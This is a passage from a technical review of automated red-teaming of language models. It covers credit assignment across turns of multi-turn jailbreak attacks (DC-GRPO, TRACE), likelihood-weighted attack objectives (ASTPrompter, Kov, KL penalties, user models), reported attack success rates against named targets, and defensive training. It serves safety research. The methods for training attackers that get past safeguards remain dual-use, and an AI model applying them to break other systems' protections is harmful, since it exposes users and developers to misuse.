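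Bullwinkel and colleagues' second score, for the pacing of the whole series, partly compensates for this, but only where the judge rates the preparation highly. They normalise the two scores separately before adding them, so that the one with the larger spread does not dominate the sum.

### Immediate plus future credit

Park and colleagues give each message credit for its own reply and for everything that follows. Let $r_t$ be the judge's score for the reply at turn $t$, and $R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$ the sum from that turn onwards. Their method, DC-GRPO, compares each with the same turn in the group's other conversations. It comes in a static and a dynamic version:

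$$\hat{A}^{\text{static}}_t = \frac{r_t - \text{mean}(r_t)}{\text{std}(r_t)} + \alpha\,\frac{R_{t+1} - \text{mean}(R_{t+1})}{\text{std}(R_{t+1})}, \qquad \hat{A}^{\text{dynamic}}_t = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(R_t)}{\text{std}(R_t)}$$

The static version sets the weight of future credit by hand, through $\alpha$, while the dynamic version bases it on how widely the scores vary. The difference matters most at the first turn, where nearly all replies may be harmless. If their scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05, a reply that scores 0.05 above average receives a full unit of immediate credit in the static version but usually much less in the dynamic one.

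Neither version counts rewards from before the message. Park and colleagues prove that giving every turn the conversation's total score, which includes those earlier rewards, can reverse the ranking of two messages. Suppose the replies in one conversation score 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and those in another score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The totals are 1.0 and 0.8, so the last message of the first conversation gets more credit, even though the last message of the second drew a far more harmful reply.

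The improvement depends on scores for intermediate replies. If only the last reply scores above zero, $R_t$ is the same at every turn, and the dynamic version gives all messages equal credit, just as broadcasting does. DC-GRPO then gives the third message of a successful attack no extra credit, even if that message contributed most to the success.

With three tries per goal and up to five turns per try, the dynamic version succeeded on 98.26 per cent of goals across four targets and the static version on 97.88 per cent. SEMA succeeded on 86.58 per cent and TROJail on 86.23 per cent. But the new attackers used a newer and larger Qwen model than the one in the SEMA comparison. With SEMA's model, the dynamic version averaged 89.1 per cent and the static version 92.9 per cent over the same targets and goals, which reduces their lead over SEMA from about 12 points to roughly 3 to 6. When only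 the last reply of a single try counted, the dynamic version scored 71.4 per cent on the training target with the newer model, and SEMA scored 71.1 per cent.

Park and colleagues also ran a closer test, in which they trained the same attacker model by assigning the final reply's score to every turn. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Test | Last score broadcast | Dynamic credit | Static credit |
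|---|---|---|---|
| Training target, three tries | 97.2 | 96.8 | 98.6 |
| Three other targets, three tries | 95.5 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Training target, one try | 84.1 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| Three other targets, one try | 84.2 | 88.7 | 87.5 |

Turn-level credit adds about three or four points with one try and at most 1.4 with three. Even the one-try gain is uncertain, because the researchers' five repeats of the evaluation do not show how much the result would vary if they retrained the attackers. DialTree's results varied by several points between training runs. The dynamic version averages 98.4 per cent on the three other targets in one of the researchers' comparisons and 96.6 in another, and this 1.8-point difference is larger than any between the methods with three tries.

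The control also differs from the turn-level methods in its reward, which depends only on the last reply. The test counts a harmful reply at any turn, so the turn-level methods train on a reward closer to the test. A control that gave every turn the sum of all the scores would better isolate the effect of dividing credit.

The evidence for including future credit is stronger. With $\alpha = 0$, which credits each message only for its own reply, the success rate with three tries on the training target was 90.6 per cent, compared with 97.3 per cent at $\alpha = 1$. On the other targets, it was 73.1 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent. GPT-oss-20B, the most resistant target, was an exception, with the attacker succeeding on about 29 per cent of goals at $\alpha = 0$, 22 per cent at $\alpha = 1$ and 14 per cent with dynamic credit.

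### A baseline that knows the state

A group baseline compares a message with messages sent at the same turn in other conversations, which may have been in very different states. Suppose the attacker that picks messages with equal chance has sent an unusual message and then an ordinary one. No third message can succeed, so the third should get zero credit. But the group's average success rate is 0.2, so the message gets −0.2 before scaling. In another conversation, the attacker has sent an ordinary message and then an unusual one, which leaves a 45 per cent chance of success. It then sends an ordinary third message, which reduces that chance to zero. This message should get −0.45, but it also gets −0.2.

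A message can also get too much credit because of a lucky earlier reply. These errors shift the credit for every message available in a given state by the same amount, so they cancel over many groups. But groups are small, with ten conversations per goal in DC-GRPO and eight in *Not All Turns Matter*. Park and colleagues note that other researchers group steps by starting state, which rarely works for free text because two conversations seldom reach the same transcript. An attacker can create such groups by branching. DialTree already tries four messages after the same reply, and comparing the outcomes of those four branches would give a baseline for that state.

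Belaire and colleagues instead train a *critic*, a neural network that estimates the value of the conversation so far. Their attacker works on two levels. A high-level policy reads the goal and the transcript and chooses a guide, such as a persona or style for the next message. A low-level policy then writes the message token by token. The high-level critic estimates the value of guide $g_t$ as

$$Q_1(s_t, g_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{reply}) - R(\text{message}) + \gamma V_1(s_{t+1})\right]$$

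where $R$ is the safety classifier's probability that a text is unsafe. The last term carries credit from later turns back to earlier ones. A well-trained critic could rate ou as promising and uo as hopeless before the target has said anything harmful. It has to learn this from the same rare successes, though, and an inaccurate critic gives the attacker misleading credit.

The low-level policy needs credit for single tokens. Belaire and colleagues start from a simple rule that credits each token with the drop in the message's score when that token is masked. The score combines the harm of the reply, the harmlessness of the message and the message's similarity to the guide. The calculation keeps the target's original reply, so it needs no further queries, but it therefore measures how the classifier's ratings change without the token, not how the target would have answered. Masking one token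 at a time also gives no credit to either of two tokens if one alone would have been enough. The full method masks subsets of tokens.

### Removing one turn at a time

TRACE, the method in *Not All Turns Matter*, takes a conversation in which the attack succeeded and removes one whole earlier turn, meaning the attacker's message and the target's reply. The attacker's last message stays unchanged, and the target generates a new reply to it. The credit $c_t$ for the removed turn is the drop in the last reply's harmfulness score.

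TRACE standardises these credits within the conversation, to $z_t$, and turns them into multipliers for the broadcast advantage. The last turn has a multiplier of 1. For each earlier turn of a conversation with $T$ turns it is

$$m_t = (1 - \lambda) + \lambda\,(T-1)\,\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s<T} e^{z_s}}$$

The multipliers average 1, so the method moves credit between turns without changing the total. Suppose that in a five-turn conversation, removing the first turn lowers the score by 0.9 and removing any of the next three changes nothing. With the published setting of $\lambda = 0.4$, the first turn gets a multiplier of 1.83 and the other three get 0.72, so each turn that made no difference still receives almost three-quarters of the broadcast credit.

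Standardising also discards the size of the effect. If removing the first turn had lowered the score by only 0.01, the multipliers would be the same, so a trivial change in the judge's score can shift as much credit as the difference between a refusal and full compliance.

For failed conversations, TRACE uses a different rule, which penalises a message more heavily if its level of harmfulness is unusual for that turn among successful attacks on the same target, or if it strays too far from the goal. This rule favours messages that resemble those in earlier successes, without estimating what each message caused. TRACE also penalises any message that the target refuses.

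The table gives average success rates with one try per goal, over three targets and three sets of goals.

| Training signal | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Outcome broadcast to every turn | 72.37 |
| With turn credit in successful conversations | 77.45 |
| With turn credit in failed conversations as well | 81.58 |
| With the refusal penalty as well | 84.96 |

The removal test accounts for 5 of the 12.6 points gained, and heuristics account for the rest. The size of each contribution is uncertain because the published confidence intervals cover the choice of goals and the randomness of the attacks but not variation between training runs. TRACE still outperformed TROJail when the judge was changed to GPT-4o, succeeding on 80.7 per cent of goals against TROJail's 62.4 per cent. The removal test needs extra replies only for successful conversations of at least three turns, and it made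 each training step take 2.4 per cent longer.

TRACE's 84.96 per cent and DC-GRPO's 98.26 per cent are not comparable, because DC-GRPO was tested with three tries per goal and on partly different targets. TROJail, which appears in both studies, scored 70.0 per cent in one and 86.2 per cent in the other.

The refusal penalty shows how local credit can overfit an attacker to its training target. An attacker trained against a Gemma model without the penalty succeeded on 70 per cent of goals against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training with the penalty reduced this to 31 per cent, although it improved the attacker's results against Gemma. Attacks also recover from refusals more easily on some targets than on others. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on GPT-oss-20B rarely did. The same refusal should therefore lower the estimated value much more for GPT-oss-20B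 than for Qwen2.5-7B.

### When a turn only looks critical

*Not All Turns Matter* classifies an earlier turn in a successful attack as critical if removing it makes the last reply safe, and as redundant otherwise. By this test, 47.1 per cent of the earlier turns were critical. In failed attacks, removing a turn made the last reply harmful in 5.9 per cent of cases.

Chance could produce such a figure. If the last reply were harmful 60 per cent of the time regardless of the earlier turns, a new reply would be safe 40 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of turns would look critical even though none mattered. To rule this out, a tester can generate a new reply with every turn left in place. *Not All Turns Matter* defends the estimator as an approximate guide by citing the higher success rates it produces, rather than with such a control.

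The experiment limits this source of error by running the target at temperature 0, where it picks the most probable token each time, so the same transcript should nearly always get the same reply. But whenever TRACE removes a turn, it inserts a sentence to mark the omission, and even that small change can alter the reply when the target's decision is close. A better control would insert that sentence without removing anything, or replace the turn with an unrelated exchange of the same length.

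If every conversation had the same chance of a harmful last reply, and removing a turn just produced a new reply with that same chance, the two percentages, 47.1 and 5.9, would add up to 100. They add up to 53, so the new replies were not independent of the conversation. The goals could still explain the shortfall, because conversations with easy goals would tend to stay successful and those with hard goals would tend to stay failed, whichever turn was removed.

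Removing one turn at a time also misassigns credit when the effect of one turn depends on another. Suppose an attack works if the transcript contains at least one of two earlier turns. The attack still works after removing either one, so both look redundant, although removing both would stop it. If the attack needs both turns, removing either one stops it, so each seems to deserve all the credit.

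The *Shapley value* from game theory avoids this by averaging a turn's effect over every order in which the turns could be added. It would give each of the two turns half the credit in both cases. For a five-turn conversation, it requires a reply for each of the 16 combinations of the four earlier turns. One of these is the original, which leaves 15 new replies, compared with four for the removal test. That is practical for a study of a few hundred conversations, but it would take a lot of compute at every step of training. Many of the combinations would also be odd transcripts in which the attacker refers to things that nobody has said.

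A third method credits each step with the change it makes in the chance of failure. When either of two turns is enough to cause the failure, the first gets the credit and the second gets none, because the first was already enough. This method is right for training an attacker, which has to learn whether a message is worth sending at a given point. Someone who wants to explain the failure afterwards may prefer the Shapley value, since the order of two interchangeable turns has little to do with their importance.

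### Credit used for defence

A developer can use the same information to find where the target should have become more careful. *Not All Turns Matter* finds 2,528 critical turns in 4,464 successful attacks, so at least 43 per cent of the conversations have no critical earlier turn. In those conversations, either the attack worked on the first turn or no single earlier turn was necessary.

When a critical turn drew a harmless reply, the defence uses a language model to rewrite the reply so that it stays helpful but is less useful for later harm. When the reply was harmful, the rewrite refuses or redirects the user. Training then teaches the target to prefer each rewritten reply to the original.

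For Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks from 62.2 to 9.0 per cent. Training without the harmless critical turns, which credit assignment had chosen, lowered it to 9.6 per cent. Each attack had 159 goals, so including those turns prevented three more successes out of 477, a difference that chance could easily produce. Nearly all the protection came from correcting harmful replies, which a developer can find without dividing credit. Including the critical turns also raised the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 32.0 to 35.6 per cent. That would fit the aim of avoiding needless refusals, but the test has only a few hundred questions, and scores on the other two tests of general ability barely changed.

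## Whose probability should score a trajectory?

In driving and aviation, the probability of a run comes from a model of traffic, pedestrians or sensor noise that is separate from both the tester and the system under test. Some models are crude, but all describe how the surroundings behave when nobody is trying to cause a failure.

For text, researchers have used three stand-ins. Some use the probability that the target model assigns to the attacker's message. Others build a separate model of how users write. Many methods that train an attacker use the probability under the attacker's starting policy, which enters the objective through the KL penalty. The formulas look alike, but a message can be probable under one of these models and extremely improbable under another.

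### How well a chat model predicts its users

If a chat model predicted users' messages well, testers could use the target's own probabilities and would need no separate user model. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, measured how well several models do this, using *perplexity*. For a text of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

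A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among five equally probable tokens.

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b on about 344,000 conversations between ChatGPT and its users. The model learned to write the user's turns and to predict when the user would stop. On messages from people whose conversations it had not seen, its perplexity was 5.60. Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model of the same size trained to write the assistant's turns, had a perplexity of 26.19 even when instructed to play a user.

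Each token of a real message is typically about 4.7 times as probable under the user model as under the chat model. These ratios multiply, so a message of twenty tokens is about 25 trillion times as probable under the user model. A tester who ranked messages by the chat model's probabilities would therefore be ranking them by something quite different from how often users send them.

The choice of user model also changes how often the target fails. GPT-4o succeeded in helping simulated users with coding and mathematics tasks 74.6 per cent of the time when an ordinary chat model played the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues attribute the drop to the indirect and incomplete way real users make requests.

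A model of this kind supplies the missing numerator $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ for importance sampling over whole conversations. However, perplexity averages over typical messages, so a model with good perplexity can still be wrong by orders of magnitude about the rare messages that cause failures. On conversations from another collection, UserLM-8b's perplexity rose to 14.92. If testers give UserLM-8b a summary of what the user wants, its probabilities apply only to users with that intent. If a message has probability 0.01 among users with a certain harmful aim, and one user in 100,000 has that aim, the message's overall probability from this source is one in ten million.

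*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses models of users differently. It searches for categories of queries, such as queries in Chinese about family roles, because real users are unlikely to type any one adversarial string. One model, trained on public collections of real queries, proposes categories, and another writes queries that fit them. Each category is scored by how badly, on average, the target's replies break a principle, such as not being sexist. A filter model also steers the search away from queries that openly ask for bad behaviour.

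Across seven target models and twelve principles, this search found worse categories than random sampling of natural categories did with the same number of queries. One target, for example, was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. The method finds failures that ordinary users could encounter, but its score does not favour common categories over rare ones.

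### The KL penalty as a likelihood term

Besides keeping an attacker close to its reference policy, the KL penalty rewards likelihood, as the definition of the divergence shows:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\ln \pi(x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\right]$$

Subtracting this with weight $\beta$ from the expected reward gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}[R(x)] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)] + \beta H(\pi)$$

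The second term on the right rewards log-likelihood under the reference policy, which serves as the nominal model does in adaptive stress testing. The last term, which adaptive stress testing lacks, contains the *entropy* $H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\ln \pi(x)]$. Entropy is zero for an attacker that always sends the same message and grows as the attacker spreads probability more widely across messages.

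Without the entropy term, each input has a fixed score, and the tester does best by always choosing the highest-scoring input. When the entropy term is included, the best policy chooses each input $x$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

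In the driving version of the three-step example, suppose that $R_E + d$ is 5, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy is the nominal model. Adaptive stress testing always returns oou. The best tester under the KL penalty produces a failure in 94 per cent of its runs. Of these failures, 89 per cent are oou, 10 per cent ouu and 1 per cent uuu, the same proportions as under the nominal model. Raising the reward makes safe runs rarer without changing these proportions. With these settings, the KL-regularised objective therefore leads to proportional sampling of failures rather than a search for the likeliest one.

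*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the two terms separate weights, which makes the objectives easy to compare.

| Weight on entropy | Weight on log-likelihood | What the best tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Repeats the most effective input |
| Zero | Positive | Repeats the input with the best sum of reward and likelihood, as in adaptive stress testing |
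| Positive | Zero | Spreads over effective inputs, however unlikely they are |
| Positive | The same | Samples the reference policy, reweighted by the reward |

Training often falls short of these theoretically optimal policies. For example, the attacker that Lee and colleagues trained with a KL penalty generated nearly identical prompts. Li and colleagues found that their attackers often settled on one simple strategy even though the objective included the entropy term. They therefore trained a series of attackers and penalised each for prompts that the earlier ones would have generated. This amounts to weighting entropy more heavily than likelihood, and it produced more varied strategies.

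The KL penalty measures plausibility only if the reference policy resembles real users and $\beta$ is large enough to matter. DialTree meets neither condition. Its reference policy is itself an attacker, and its $\beta$ is only 0.001, so one success offsets a drop of 1,000 in the natural log of a message's probability. The attacker would therefore gain by switching from a message that never works to one that always works, even if the second were almost $e^{1000}$ times less probable under the reference policy. Such a small penalty may stabilise training, but it puts almost no limit on what the attacker sends.

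### ASTPrompter

ASTPrompter carries adaptive stress testing over to language models most directly. Hardy and colleagues, who revised their 2024 paper in 2025, use the target's own probability. The text so far, $s$, begins with a comment from the discussion site Reddit. The attacker adds a passage $x$, and the target continues with a passage $y$. The reward is

$$R = \alpha\,u(y) + \zeta\,u(x, y) + \gamma\,\frac{\ln p_{\text{target}}(x \mid s)}{|x|}$$

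Here $u$ is the probability of unsafe text according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the attacker's passage. The first term scores the target's passage alone, and the second scores both passages together. The third is the average log-probability per token that the target assigns to the attacker's passage, or equivalently the negative log of that passage's perplexity.

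In adaptive stress testing, the failure reward has to be large enough for every relevant failure to outrank every harmless run. Hardy and colleagues instead trade off unsafety against probability. They scale each unsafety term to lie between 0 and 1 and set $\gamma$ to 0.25 in their main test. A rise from 0 to 1 in one unsafety term then offsets a loss of 4 nats per token, so the attacker gains even if each token becomes up to about 55 times less probable. A side effect of the second unsafety term is that the attacker can raise it by writing unsafe text itself.

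Training uses a branching tree of exchanges. From each starting comment, the attacker writes two alternative passages and the target continues both. The attacker then writes two more after each continuation, for three rounds in all. A complete tree has seven pairs of alternatives and fourteen continuations by the target. Hardy and colleagues rank each pair by the reward and train the attacker to prefer the winner, with a method called *identity preference optimisation*. It minimises

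$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the log of the attacker's odds of choosing the winner over the loser, minus the same quantity for a reference policy. With $\beta = 0.01$, training pushes $h$ towards 50 and no further. The target value is the same however large the difference in reward was, so only the ranking matters.

As Hardy and colleagues describe it, each ranking uses only the reward for that exchange. So although the tree gives the attacker many different contexts, a passage gets no credit for an unsafe reply that it makes possible two rounds later. The attacker also starts as a copy of the target, so the reference policy and the likelihood model in the reward are the same. Keeping the attacker near its reference policy therefore adds a second, indirect preference for text to which the target assigns high probability.

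In the main test, the target was Llama 3.1 8B, and attacks started from held-out Reddit comments that Llama Guard had not rated unsafe. Each attacker had three rounds. The comparison included AdvPrompter, an earlier method that trains a language model on its own successful attacks. A passage counted as unsafe if the classifier gave it a probability above one half of being unsafe.

| Attacker | Log-perplexity of its passages | Target's text unsafe (per cent) | Both passages together unsafe (per cent) |
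|---|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 3.67 | 39.0 | 57.1 |
| Llama fine-tuned on a set of toxicity prompts | 3.53 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| Llama without extra training | 3.07 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| AdvPrompter | 4.42 | 5.7 | 13.0 |
| Provocative prompts written by people | 4.28 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Hardy and colleagues summarise this as an attack success rate 5.1 times higher, with inputs 2.1 times more likely. The two figures seem to come from different comparisons. The likelihood figure matches the comparison with AdvPrompter, since $e^{4.415 - 3.667}$ is 2.1, but ASTPrompter beats AdvPrompter on unsafe text by a factor of almost seven. The factor of about five fits the comparison with the fine-tuned Llama model, whose passages were slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's.

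The figure of 2.1 is also per token. If both attackers wrote twenty-token passages with these averages, ASTPrompter's would be about three million times as probable as AdvPrompter's. The same arithmetic weakens another of the paper's conclusions, that the attack hardly changes perplexity compared with the untrained model. The difference of 0.6 nats per token makes a twenty-token passage about 160,000 times less probable.

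The main results come from a single training run, and Llama Guard supplied both the training reward and the test scores. An attacker that had learned to exploit the classifier's errors would also do well on this test. A separate set of tests again had Llama attack a copy of itself, but the target's text had an average unsafety score of 0.23 instead of 0.43. Hardy and colleagues do not explain the difference.

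Those tests paired four models as attackers and targets. The scores depended almost entirely on the attacker. As an attacker, Mistral 7B scored at least 0.66 against every target, while TinyLlama never scored above 0.07. Hardy and colleagues suspect that Mistral's developers took fewer safety precautions in its initial training. That would better explain why a model is easy to attack than why it is good at attacking, so the attacker and target labels in the published results may be swapped.

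Hardy and colleagues traced the trade-off between success and likelihood by training attackers with values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. Compared with the other attackers, those trained with a low $\gamma$ drew more unsafe text but wrote less likely passages. But among passages from the same attacker, the likelier ones succeeded more often. A tester who rewards success alone therefore misses some attacks that are nearly as effective and much more probable.

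This experiment studies text continuation rather than chat. The target is a base model, trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. When such a model writes a long text alone, its earlier passages become the context for later ones, so its own probability is the right measure of how often a dangerous passage will arise without an attacker. In a chat, however, a person writes the passage. The human-written prompts in the table had a higher perplexity than the untrained model's own text, so the target can assign a low probability to text that people actually write.

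Hardy and colleagues intend the method for safety work during a model's initial training, where examples of bad text may be more useful if they are likely to occur. They trained a GPT-2 model to avoid their attacker's passages, and the average unsafety score of its replies fell by 44 per cent on one set of attacks and 53 per cent on another. The score for each attack and reply together fell by only 12 to 15 per cent, partly because it includes the attacker's text.

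### Kov

*Kov* (Moss, 2024) also combines a Markov decision process, Monte Carlo tree search and a likelihood term. It searches for a short string of tokens to attach to a harmful request. The state is the request with its current string, an action replaces the string, and the search looks several replacements ahead. The search runs mostly on an open model whose internals it can use, and occasionally checks the results against the closed model under attack. The open model also supplies the likelihood, so the score measures how likely the string is under a stand-in for the target.

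Moss added the likelihood term to make the strings easier to interpret. The strings had an average log-perplexity of 12.9, compared with 14.3 for an earlier method without the term, so each token was about four times as probable. They were still far from ordinary language, since a model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in the open model's vocabulary would give any string a log-perplexity of only 10.4.

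The evidence for the attack is weak. Moss tested only five requests on GPT-3.5. The model complied with three without any added string, four with the earlier method and all five with Kov. None of the methods worked on the version of GPT-4 available at the time. Kov is now mainly of historical interest, as an early attempt to apply this kind of tree search to language models. Later attackers mostly choose whole messages instead of single tokens.

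Researchers still use perplexity as a sign of readability. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) train attackers on a reward for unsafe prompts and report the prompts' low perplexity as evidence that people can read them. However, a prompt can be readable even if no ordinary user would send it.

### Totals and averages

ASTPrompter and Kov both average the log-probability over tokens. The sum over tokens is the logarithm of a message's actual probability, and it can rank messages in the opposite order from the average. Suppose one message has five tokens with log-probabilities of −3 each, and another has twenty tokens at −2 each. The sums are −15 and −40. The second message has the higher average, but the first is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, times as probable.

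Researchers have a practical reason to average log-likelihood over tokens. Every additional token lowers the total, so an attacker rewarded for total log-likelihood will tend to write very short messages. Lee and colleagues, who use the total, show three grammatical prompts that were almost equally effective but had log-likelihoods of −83, −88 and −26. The first two were longer, which explains only part of the gap, because their scores per word were also about twice as negative.

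An attacker can exploit averaging by padding a message with predictable words. Adding fifteen tokens at −0.1 each to the five-token message raises its average from −3 to −0.8, even though the longer message is less probable. Averaging also no longer matches the goal of adaptive stress testing, which is to find the most likely failure. A sum of per-message averages is not the trajectory's log-probability, so the failure with the highest sum need not be the most likely one.

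The total has a different weakness because it measures the probability of one exact wording. A user can word the same request in many ways, and longer requests usually allow more wordings. If 72 billion different twenty-token messages made the same request with the same probability, that request would be as common as the five-token message. Testers who want to know how often users make a request should add up the probabilities of all its wordings. The categories of Rahn and colleagues come closer to this, since each covers many possible queries.

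### When the target samples its reply

The randomness of the target's replies changes which messages the adaptive stress testing reward favours. If a sequence of messages has probability $p$ under the nominal model and fails with probability $\rho$, its expected total reward is

$$\ln p + \rho R_E - (1 - \rho)d = \ln p + \rho(R_E + d) - d$$

The last term is the same for every sequence, so it does not affect the choice, and the table omits it. In the table, $K$ stands for $R_E + d$, and the last column includes the harmful reply as part of the path.

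| Sequence | Chance of failure | Score with sampled replies | Score of the path with its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ooo | 0 | −0.32 | −0.32 (safe reply) |
| oou | 0.2 | −2.51 + 0.2$K$ | −4.12 + $K$ |
| ouu | 0.9 | −4.71 + 0.9$K$ | −4.82 + $K$ |
| uuu | 0.5 | −6.91 + 0.5$K$ | −7.60 + $K$ |

The sequence oou causes 65 per cent of the failures in ordinary use, but in the third column it is never the best choice. If $K$ is below 4.88, the tester earns the most by sending ooo, which never causes a failure. Above 4.88, it earns the most by sending ouu. The sequence oou earns more than ooo only if $K$ exceeds 10.99, and by then ouu earns far more than either.

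This is because the two probabilities enter the score differently. Sending ouu instead of oou makes the messages nine times less likely, which lowers the score by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ whatever the reward. The higher chance of success adds $0.7K$, which grows with the reward. In driving, a large $R_E$ only ensures that the tester finds a failure, but in a chat, a large enough $R_E$ makes likelihood almost irrelevant, so the tester searches for the most effective attack instead of the most likely failure.

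Counting the reply's probability as part of the path restores the original meaning, because the tester then compares complete paths, as in the aircraft studies, instead of averaging over replies. The most likely failing path is then oou followed by a harmful reply, with probability 0.081 × 0.2 = 0.0162. It scores higher than every other failing path at any value of $K$, and higher than ooo once $K$ exceeds $\ln(0.729/0.0162) = \ln 45 \approx 3.81$.

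A search that records its best run but leaves out the reply's probability makes the opposite mistake. Suppose ooo also drew a harmful reply once in a million conversations. A search that ran long enough to find one would record that run as the best failure, because ooo has the most likely messages. But the whole path would have a probability of only about 7 in 10 million, and the path through oou is over 20,000 times more likely.

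In this calculation, the reply's probability must be the chance of any harmful reply, not of one exact text. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* calls this chance the elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sending the same messages repeatedly. About 400 replies are enough to estimate a chance of 0.2 with a relative error of 10 per cent. For very small chances, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a method that needs fewer replies than repeated sampling. A full estimate also needs the probability of the messages.

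Attackers with a KL penalty have the same problem. With a reward of $\rho K$, $\beta = 1$ and $K = 5$, the best attacker sends ouu almost four times as often as oou. If the reward is $\ln \rho$ instead, the best attacker sends each sequence with probability proportional to $p\rho$, which gives the correct shares of 65, 33 and 2 per cent. Li and colleagues use a reward of this form when they want the target to produce one particular text.

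The averaging over replies has to come before the logarithm. Lee and colleagues instead take the logarithm of the classifier's score for each reply and then average. Suppose a prompt's replies score 0.99 one time in five and 0.001 otherwise. The average score is about 0.2, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a score of only 0.004. A prompt like this, which works only occasionally, would therefore get about one-fiftieth of the weight it should have in a fair sample of failures.

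### When someone chooses the input

None of these corrections addresses the security objection that someone misusing the model chooses every message. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that adversarial prompts can make unlikely failures probable.

An attack's low likelihood protects the target only if it helps a filter recognise the attack. A filter that blocks text with high perplexity would probably stop Kov's strings, but it would do little against an escalation attack, in which each message can look ordinary.

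The objection is correct about misuse, but it does not make likelihood useless, because the scores answer different questions.

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model of traffic, pedestrians or noise | How probable is this run on the road? |
| Target's own probability | How probable is it that the target would write this passage itself? |
| Model of users | How probable is it that a user would send this message at this point? |
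| Attacker's starting policy | How far has training moved the attacker? |
| Average log-probability per token | How predictable is the wording, regardless of length? |
| Success rate without likelihood | How reliably can someone who chooses the messages cause harm? |

A developer who wants the total number of failures needs both the user model and the success rate. In the three-step example, suppose one conversation in a thousand comes from a misuser who always sends ouu. Misusers then cause only 3.5 per cent of all failures, because ordinary conversations fail so often. Now suppose the developer reduces the failure rate of ordinary conversations to one in a million, but the misusers' attack still works 90 per cent of the time. Misusers then cause 99.9 per cent of the failures. As a target becomes safer in ordinary use, the probability of a message under ordinary use becomes less informative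 about the remaining harm.
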